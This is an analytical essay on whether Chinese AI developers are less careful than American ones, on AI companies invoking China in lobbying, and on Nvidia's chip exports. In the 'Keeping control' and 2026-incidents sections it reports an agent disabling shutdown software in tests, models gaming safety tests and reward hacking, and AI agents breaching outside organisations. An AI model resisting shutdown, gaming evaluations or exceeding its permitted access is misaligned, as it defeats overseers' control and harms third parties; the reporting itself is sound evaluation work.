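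SemiAnalysis gave no American figure, so the 3.6 percent figure doesn't measure the gap between the countries. American companies also release small and experimental models with little documentation. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous abilities covering cyber attacks, biology and loss of control, which is more useful for judging frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

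A company that doesn't publish safety results may still run safety tests. According to Arab 48, DeepSeek says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks and has internal systems for managing risk. Outsiders can't verify this, so rivals have little basis for deciding whether to trust DeepSeek. Secrecy can therefore encourage rivals to race even when the secretive company is careful.

### Keeping control

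A model that refuses criminal requests may still disobey a user who wants to switch it off. In October 2026 Fangcun ran 34 behavioral evaluations of an agent based on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017. It found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. That figure fell to 2 percent when the instructions explicitly told the model to allow shutdown.

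Fangcun took no funding, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. Global Times reports that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas, and Li described the problems as common to the industry. The 39 percent figure can't be used to rank the two countries unless someone runs the same test on American models.

The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose within months from near zero to almost the American level. Good test results are therefore becoming weaker evidence that either country's models are safe.

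Chinese developers and universities also do alignment research. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking, which happens when a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the team concluded that this was an "inevitable consequence" of prolonged training towards an imperfect goal. But a company that understands a problem may still release a model that has it.

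Concordia AI's monitoring of models from both countries supports some of the American findings. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives the GPT and Claude families consistently low risk scores for cyber attacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Risk scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and later declined. This evidence is useful because Concordia AI is a Chinese organisation with no obvious reason to favour American companies. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

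### What Chinese rules require

Some Chinese rules are stricter than anything in US federal law. Developers must put public AI services through a filing and registration process that resembles licensing, according to AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review*. The government can also change companies' behaviour quickly. Since July 2026, platforms whose companion chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users have had to submit a security assessment. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down the feature for creating such chatbots before the deadline.

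But the registration tests mainly concern content, discrimination and other domestic issues. Chinese officials use "safety" partly to mean political safety, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI. CAISI found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, which a Chinese regulator might see as compliance. Passing a political test doesn't show that a model would refuse to explain how to make a pathogen.

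Chinese authorities have started to address the dangers that worry Anthropic. In a September 2026 framework written under the internet regulator's supervision, China's national cybersecurity standards committee warned of models that obtain resources without permission, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. The framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, according to SemiAnalysis. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank also acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

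Voluntary measures go further on paper. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia AI, published a framework for frontier risks along with its own test results. The framework sets "red lines" at which a developer should suspend a model's development or deployment. Yet AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them by late 2025. It describes compliance elsewhere as patchy.

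### Grades for companies in both countries

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies from both countries by the same standards. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts, including one from Beijing, then graded each company. The table leaves out the French company Mistral, which came last.

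| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | B− | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US) | C | C | C+ | D |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D− | C− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D− | C− | F | F |
| xAI (US) | F | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | D− | F | F |

The three leading American companies are clearly ahead of the Chinese ones overall, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat xAI, and they also beat Meta on current harms. An American developer that wants to keep AI out of careless hands therefore has reason to worry about a domestic rival. Nationality is at best a rough guide to how careful a developer is, because the differences among American companies are larger than the difference between Meta and Z.ai.

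Some of the gap reflects what the index measures. One domain covers information sharing, and one indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and xAI didn't answer it. None of the Chinese companies has published a safety framework, which lowers their grades even if they have good internal rules. The experts also decide for themselves how to weigh the evidence. Still, publishing is part of safety, because outsiders can't correct a flaw they don't know about.

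The existential safety column matters most for the argument that rivals are less careful, because it covers research and plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. The highest grade in it is D+. The institute also found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

### The American incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, as The Indian Express reports.

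These breaches count against the premise that the leaders are careful. The developers had written policies and relatively good grades, but their agents still exceeded the limits the developers had set. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence before these July disclosures, so its grades do not reflect them.

The two companies told the public about incidents, though no comprehensive federal law required them to. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubts that a Chinese company would do the same. China requires companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and announced that future findings would go through state databases.

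Chinese technical papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None of the papers Colville reviewed describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outside party. Chinese companies may have contained their agents better, had less capable agents, or not disclosed such incidents. The public record doesn't show which, so it would be wrong to treat either the American disclosures or the lack of similar Chinese reports as a count of accidents.

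The incidents also show that the company with the most capable agents meets new kinds of failure first, before anyone has learned how to prevent them. It therefore has to be more careful than its followers to be equally safe.

### Would the gap hold for stronger systems?

The evidence supports a limited form of the claim that rivals are less careful. The leading American companies publish more about safety than their Chinese competitors, and several Chinese models have given more help with dangerous requests. This matters for misuse, but it is a weak reason for American developers to speed up, because a criminal who wants a model without safeguards can download a Chinese one even if an American company is ahead.

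Speed matters more if the first company to build a very powerful AI will determine whether people keep control of it. The relevant comparison is then how likely each company would be to lose control of that future system. A refusal rate of 6 or 92 percent under a jailbreak doesn't measure that likelihood, because a model's willingness to answer questions about weapons doesn't establish whether it would resist shutdown or follow its operator's instructions faithfully.

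Practices may also change before such a system exists. Fangcun found improvements between DeepSeek versions, and American companies have loosened some of their promises. The Chinese government could add tests of dangerous abilities to its legally binding registration system, or it could keep treating loss of control as a distant problem. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

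## Commercial interests argued in security terms

American AI companies have cited competition with China in disputes over safety laws, copyright and building permits. They also stood to make or save money in each dispute. A commercial motive can relate to a security motive in three ways.

Commercial and security motives align when commercial success funds a national lead in AI. Companies, not governments, make most of the breakthroughs in AI, according to Responsible Statecraft's opinion article *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. A government that wants advanced AI can therefore let customers and investors pay for much of the research.

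The motives conflict when a profitable sale strengthens a rival, as critics say of selling AI chips to China.

People can also present a commercial motive as a security one. A company that wants to avoid a costly rule may talk about China because lawmakers care more about national security than about its profits. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI start wanting American companies to succeed once he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. Governments can similarly protect a domestic industry and call it a security measure.

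When a company gives a security reason for a policy that would make it money, it is hard to tell whether commercial and security interests really coincide or the company is presenting a commercial interest as a security one. The test is whether the security benefit would justify the policy if nobody made money from it.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to write and follow plans to prevent critical harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The state's attorney general would have enforced the law, and California would have set up a Board of Frontier Models.

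In a letter to Wiener that August, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and asked for federal regulation instead. It gave two security reasons, that federal agencies know more about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". The letter doesn't mention China again and says more about California's economy, warning that engineers would leave the state. According to Responsible Statecraft, other opponents of the bill also relied widely on economic arguments, although security arguments work better in Washington. If the bill failed, OpenAI would avoid legal duties that the state could enforce against it.

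The point about expertise has merit, since much of what governments know about such weapons is classified. But Congress had passed no law that could take the bill's place. OpenAI pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, companies' voluntary promises, and bills still before Congress. Five months later President Trump rescinded the order in one of his first acts in office, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

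### The push for a moratorium on state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The law professors Arbel and Tokson collected some of the arguments for it. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist complained that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements for the moratorium included the line "we can't let China get the upper hand".

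The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025, but the industry kept pressing for a federal law that would pre-empt, or override, state laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework that would do this. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the industry's largest political committee, urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

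AI companies stood to save the cost of following many different state laws. If Congress passed nothing to replace those laws, the companies would also save the cost of following any AI law. The complaint that laws differ from state to state is reasonable, especially for a small company that can't afford lawyers in every state. But a strict national law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one. The problem doesn't justify leaving states without rules for ten years while Congress has none of its own.

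Responsible Statecraft reports that Meta spent over $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group that ran ads calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation".

### OpenAI's requests to the White House

In March 2025 the White House was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan. The submission from OpenAI (2025) linked several requests about domestic rules to China:

| Request | Reason involving China | What OpenAI stood to gain |
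|---|---|---|
| Exempt companies that work voluntarily with the federal government from state laws on frontier model safety, and protect them from liability | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones | Fewer binding duties and less legal risk |
| Treat training on copyrighted works as "fair use", which requires no permission or payment | Chinese developers will use the same works anyway | No licence fees, and a stronger defence in copyright lawsuits |
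| Speed up permits for power plants and other AI infrastructure, perhaps with a national security waiver from environmental review | China can gather energy and money quickly | Computing capacity sooner and at lower cost |

On copyright, OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American companies had no fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". This is an exaggeration, because OpenAI says in the same submission that a model's intelligence depends on the resources used to train and run it, and data is only one of these, alongside compute. Congress could also let developers train on any published work for a fixed fee, which would give American companies the same data as Chinese ones at a higher price. OpenAI's argument is stronger against rules that let authors refuse to have their work used for training, as in the European Union, because enough refusals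 would leave American developers with less data.

OpenAI's request for pre-emption marked a change in its position. In 2024 it had argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead of California. Now it proposed a federal partnership that would be "purely voluntary and optional", and it named SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, as an example of the state laws from which participants should be exempt. In return, participating companies would have told the government about new capabilities and risks.

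### How common is the argument?

The White House received 10,068 comments on its plan. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used an AI model to classify them all by the views they expressed. The model set aside 485 as having no useful policy content, which left 9,583. The researchers also read 45 submissions closely, including 16 from large technology companies, 4 from venture capital firms and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks.

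Researchers found that industry submissions focused on American leadership, national security and innovation, and generally asked for little regulation. Frontier developers and internet platforms tended to favour speed, while older business suppliers more often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Hardly any companies argued for safety measures, though Anthropic did. Civil society groups put more weight on trust, civil liberties and reducing harm.

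The classification of all 10,068 comments can't separate security motives from economic ones. The researchers told the model to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition, and they listed "national competitiveness" among the typical phrases. A company worried only about exports could have received that label. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers compared two AI models, their labels matched for about 99 percent of the organisation types but only about 85 percent of the views.

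*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds national security language in the submissions of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon. Amazon wrote that open markets and "technological dynamism" best serve America's economic and security interests. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that regulating AI at the national level was critical to national security, according to Digital Money Box's *White House receives over 10,000 comments on AI development plan*.

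*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between countries. One of them, Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia, warned senators not to adopt regulations like China's. OpenAI warned in its submission that Chinese developers would have more freedom than American ones. Companies have therefore used China both as an example of too much regulation and as a competitor that escapes it. Both claims could be true if they concern different rules, but both imply that American companies should face fewer rules.

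### The political committees of 2026

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the rules. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of the candidates. Two networks of super PACs and nonprofits fought over AI regulation in the midterm elections of November 2026:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
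|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Main funders | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

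The spending and results are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own spending total. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Half of that came from Anthropic, which stipulated that its gift could not go towards elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The condition may matter less than it seems, because a nonprofit that receives $40 million for other work can spend more of its remaining money on elections. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to oppose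 state regulation.

Both sides had a commercial stake. OpenAI's investors would gain from lighter rules. Stricter rules would apply to Anthropic too, but it already spends heavily on safety testing, so a law requiring every developer to test its models would probably cost its rivals more.

Leading the Future presented its cause in security terms, announcing with its first ads that it wanted members of Congress who "don't play ideological games with America's economic and national security future" (Leading the Future, 2025). One of those ads, supporting Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, was about investing in technology to beat China and did not mention AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

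Later ads often didn't mention AI either. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns by the two networks. Each network praised or attacked Trump depending on whose votes it wanted. Leading the Future's money paid for one ad calling Gober a "MAGA warrior" and another praising a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for fighting "against MAGA". Many voters therefore heard neither the economic nor the security case for the policy the donors wanted.

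The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, by Sledge's count. Fortune (2026) reports $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, apparently including spending by other safety groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised to take no cues from either side.

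Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that it had more influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that in South Carolina, where the race was open, two committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost. The winners backed by Public First included Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

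The money didn't reliably buy agreement either. McAdams won and called for federal guardrails on AI. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. But the industry needs less from Congress than its opponents do, because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. After the election, the committee's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

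### Interested parties can be right

None of this shows that the security arguments are false. A company can profit from a policy that the country also needs. An arms maker, for example, may be right that an army is short of shells.

Some people with no AI company to protect also worry about China. Cole McFaul, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agreed in GZERO Media (2025) that keeping America's lead in AI is "a national security imperative". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account of private background conversations in which President Biden's senior officials raised concerns about ethics and jobs but always came back to China. The paper also quotes a critic who points out that many prominent promoters of the race story "stand to benefit from it directly".

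McFaul's agreement supports only the general aim of keeping America ahead in AI. Someone can share that aim and still want developers to pay authors or test whether their models could help with biological weapons. Arbel and Tokson note that advanced economies weigh technological leadership against the harms of unregulated markets in medicines, chemicals and cars. They object that talk of a race makes deregulation seem necessary when it is one option among several.

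### Four tests of a stated motive

Four questions help to judge whether a security argument stands in for a commercial one:

1. Does the position cost its holder money?
2. Does the position hold when the holder's interests change?
3. Does the remedy fit the stated danger?
4. Do disinterested experts share the view?

A profit motive is a poor explanation for a position that would lose a company money. It could explain the campaigns against SB 1047 and for the moratorium, and OpenAI's requests on copyright and state laws, because all of these would have saved AI companies money. Donations are weak evidence against a profit motive, since a donor may expect to earn the money back through more favorable rules. Some AI developers' positions on chip exports are harder to explain by profit, because they may cost the developers money.

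Meta's record on China looks inconsistent. It funded a group that called AI regulation "pro-China", but it published the weights of its Llama models, and DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on them. Concern about China seems to have mattered more to Meta when it helped the company avoid rules than when it would have limited its releases. Meta could answer that open models spread American technology around the world. OpenAI opposed state rules throughout its shift from seeking federal regulation to seeking a voluntary partnership. That shift is weaker evidence, because a new president had taken office in between and OpenAI may only have been asking for what it could get.

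Some of the requested remedies address the danger better than others. If the danger is a Chinese lead, more electricity for data centres addresses it directly. Even Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race, think a lasting lead would depend on chip design, data centres and power generation. The security argument for free use of copyrighted books is weaker, because a paid licence would supply the same data. Blocking SB 1047 is the least suitable remedy if the danger includes terrorists with biological weapons, which the bill was partly meant to prevent.

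Some security experts sided with Wiener against the companies, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, according to Longterm Wiki. They had as good a claim to speak for national security as OpenAI did. But experts without a commercial interest can be hard to find. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the national commission that warned in 2021 of losing the lead to China. He later founded a company that develops AI attack drones and funded a think tank on competition in technology, as Responsible Statecraft reports. He may have done both because he believed the warning.

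That possibility limits all four tests. People often work for or invest in what they already believe in, so a profitable position may be sincere. A company may also take a costly position because it expects to gain trust or to hurt a rival more than itself.

People at the same company can also have different motives. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the best-known funder of Leading the Future, while some OpenAI employees gave money to Public First. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million because staff protested.

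Whether Brockman or a lobbyist sincerely believes that state AI laws help China doesn't determine whether the claim is true. Judging a law like SB 1047 would require measuring how much it slows American developers and how much harm it prevents.

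## Chip makers and the case for selling to China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling AI chips to China makes the United States stronger, but Nvidia also earns money from those sales. Some lawmakers don't want to hear the argument from him. In December 2025 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped a meeting with Huang because he wanted objective advice and Huang has "more money than the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* But Huang could be right, and recent sales figures make it possible to check parts of his case.

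He makes three claims, which appear in Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* and The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026):

1. Sales abroad pay for the research that keeps American chip makers ahead.
2. Countries that run their AI on American chips come to depend on the United States.
3. Bans hand Chinese customers to Huawei, which then becomes a stronger competitor everywhere.

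Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, so he isn't asking for unlimited sales.

### Do Chinese customers pay for the research?

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China. That was about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia then stopped these shipments. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company still expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter without any data-centre chip sales to China. Nvidia's research budget therefore doesn't currently depend on China.

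An open market would bring in more. In 2025 Huang put China's AI market at $50 billion. Even if Nvidia won all of it, the extra revenue would be less than the $65.3 billion profit the company made in that single quarter of 2026.

Selling a chip to China adds to the maker's research budget only if nobody else would have bought it. In November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies forecast that new export rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue the next year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, replied that the rules would not reduce revenue at all because the backlog of orders for its newest chips was so large, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, and export policy mostly affects who gets the chips. The argument that sales to China fund research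 is somewhat stronger for older chips such as the H200, which may have fewer other buyers, and it would be stronger for all chips if the AI boom ended.

### Would China come to depend on American chips?

Most AI programmers write software for Nvidia's chips with the company's CUDA tools. A developer who switches to Huawei has to adapt that software and retrain staff. If Chinese companies never switched, the United States could threaten to cut off their supply. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, likened this strategy to a drug dealer's, since Nvidia wants to "hook" China and then have power over it.

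Amodei thinks the plan cannot work. In January 2026 he wrote that China is determined to build its own chip industry, which will take many years, and that American sales would only give it "a big boost during that time". Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips, so he isn't a neutral judge either.

The Chinese government's behaviour mostly supports him. In August 2026 Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that China had restricted sales of some H200s that the US government had already licensed. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were later waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely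 refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

Chinese companies would probably buy far more American chips if their government let them. Beijing is therefore accepting slower AI development now to avoid relying on a foreign supplier. This suggests that Huang is right that dependence would give the United States power, but that China's leaders see this too and are acting to prevent it.

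The strategy also conflicts with American security limits. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that the United States can't sell China degraded chips because "They won't accept that". Making China dependent would take a supply large enough to help its AI developers and perhaps its armed forces, since a supply small and weak enough to be harmless would leave most Chinese computing on other hardware. Washington would also lose its influence by using it, because each time it cuts off a chip, Chinese buyers have another reason to learn to work with Huawei's.

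Huang has a better case in countries with no chip maker of their own to protect. A data-centre company in Malaysia or Brazil will buy from whoever will sell to it, and its government has little reason to turn American chips away. This supports selling American chips freely to most of the world, but it doesn't show that China would become dependent on them.

### Does a ban help Huawei?

American chip sales to China hurt Huawei only if Huawei is short of customers. In that case, an Nvidia chip sold there can replace a Huawei chip and reduce Huawei's revenue. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, the Nvidia chip adds to China's total compute without taking sales from Huawei.

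Factory capacity seems to have limited China's supply of homegrown AI chips, at least until recently. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Between December 2025 and May 2026, chip companies applied for permission to send 3.4 million American AI chips to China, 17 times as many. The comparison is an imprecise measure of the shortage, because Huawei's output has probably grown since 2025 and buyers who expect officials to cut their orders may ask for more than they need. But the applications would have to be enormously inflated for the gap to disappear.

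Smuggling is weaker evidence that Chinese chips are in short supply. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Smugglers wouldn't take the risk if Chinese chips were plentiful and just as good, but their buyers may care more about the quality of Nvidia's chips than about the shortage of Chinese ones.

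Huang's argument makes more sense over a longer period. Guaranteed customers would give Huawei money to invest, and their complaints would help it improve its chips and software. But when Washington allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing limited the imports and encouraged technology companies to use domestic processors, which protected Huawei's market even without an American ban.

Three years of earlier bans may still have hardened China's attitude, but the Chinese government had already made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in its "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015.

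The United States can also slow Huawei by restricting the equipment that its suppliers need to make chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that these controls were crucial to keeping America's technological edge. The controls don't stop Nvidia from selling finished chips, so someone could accept all of Huang's argument about Huawei and still support them.

### From the diffusion rule to a share of the revenue

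In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips with few restrictions, while most other countries faced import limits. China stayed under the existing near-ban. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

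The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). This was a victory for chip makers, but it mattered most for sales to countries such as India and the Gulf states.

In April 2025 the administration began to require a licence to sell the H20 in China, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits, and sales stopped. In July Nvidia said the government would grant the licences. In August the White House announced a deal under which Nvidia and AMD could sell chips in China if they gave the US government 15 percent of the revenue.

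The payment is hard to defend on security grounds. It doesn't make a chip less useful to an army, and if the chip was harmless, the government had no security reason to restrict it. The deal also gave the government a financial stake in the sales it was supposed to regulate.

### American buyers first?

Later in 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. China hawks and AI safety advocates fought for it, as did Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, which would have had less competition for scarce chips. The White House lobbied against it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*.

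Nvidia argued that the bill was unnecessary because the company would never deprive American customers of chips. Huang told reporters on 3 December that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", which was close to the bill's purpose. But he also called the bill "even more detrimental to the United States" than the diffusion rule. If Nvidia always served Americans first, a requirement to do so should have meant little more than paperwork and delay. Its opposition suggests that it expected the bill to block some sales.

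Lawmakers left the measure out of the annual defence bill that month. Both sides had argued on national security grounds, and the businesses on both sides had money at stake.

### How the H200 became exportable

Days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. The H200 is still two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

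BIS published the formal rule on 15 January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It attached several conditions, which Financial Express lists:

- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
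- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff. Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is also Nvidia's argument. The protection for American buyers resembled the idea behind the GAIN AI Act, but BIS can change its rules more easily than Congress can change a law.

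### 879,000 approvals and far fewer deliveries

In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish BIS's chip licence data, which had not been public before. BIS had approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested, about 26 percent, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

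The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for 31 percent of the total, which is consistent with what Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). He complained that more than 30 percent went to such firms and called this "astonishing". One US department therefore approved sales to companies that another had named as a military concern. A place on the list doesn't show that a company would give its chips to the armed forces, since Tencent and Alibaba also run huge consumer businesses.

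By May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The published data still listed large orders for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as not shipped, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

Nvidia's sales figures also suggest that it had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as revenue, unless the reported number of chips is too high. Its $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, while a single H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars.

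Even small deliveries can reach buyers that US export controls are meant to exclude. In October, a Chinese university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s despite being on a US export blacklist, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

### What Nvidia spent on lobbying

Federal filings show that Nvidia spent $90,000 on lobbying in 2022 and nearly $5 million in 2025. The number of lobbyists working for it rose from four to 34. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose directors include Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spent $1.8 million in 2025, a record for the group. These figures come from CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026).

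The CBS News headline describes a campaign of nearly $10.5 million, but Nvidia and the association together spent less than $6.8 million in 2025. The association's $1.8 million already includes the $250,000 it paid to outside firms. The remaining $3.7 million or more might come from other years, but CBS News doesn't show how it reached the total.

Even the smaller sum is more than the companies spent lobbying on China, because the totals in the filings cover every subject they lobbied on. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia also discussed 6G networks, quantum computing and competition policy with officials.

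Nvidia spent $2.2 million on lobbying in that quarter, Anthropic $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, each a record for the company, according to figures from The Verge cited in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Anthropic, which lobbied on export controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act among other topics, spent almost as much as Nvidia with about a seventh of Nvidia's revenue, so Nvidia did not win its argument simply by outspending the other side.

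Nvidia's access to officials probably mattered more than its lobbying budget, which for all of 2025 equaled about ten minutes of its profit in the autumn quarter of 2026. Huang could discuss export controls with Trump in person, and sources told CBS News that Teter sometimes called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler several times a day. A former Commerce official claimed that the department came to put Nvidia's success ahead of national security. A former official of the trade association said that Nvidia had stopped it from even acknowledging security concerns.

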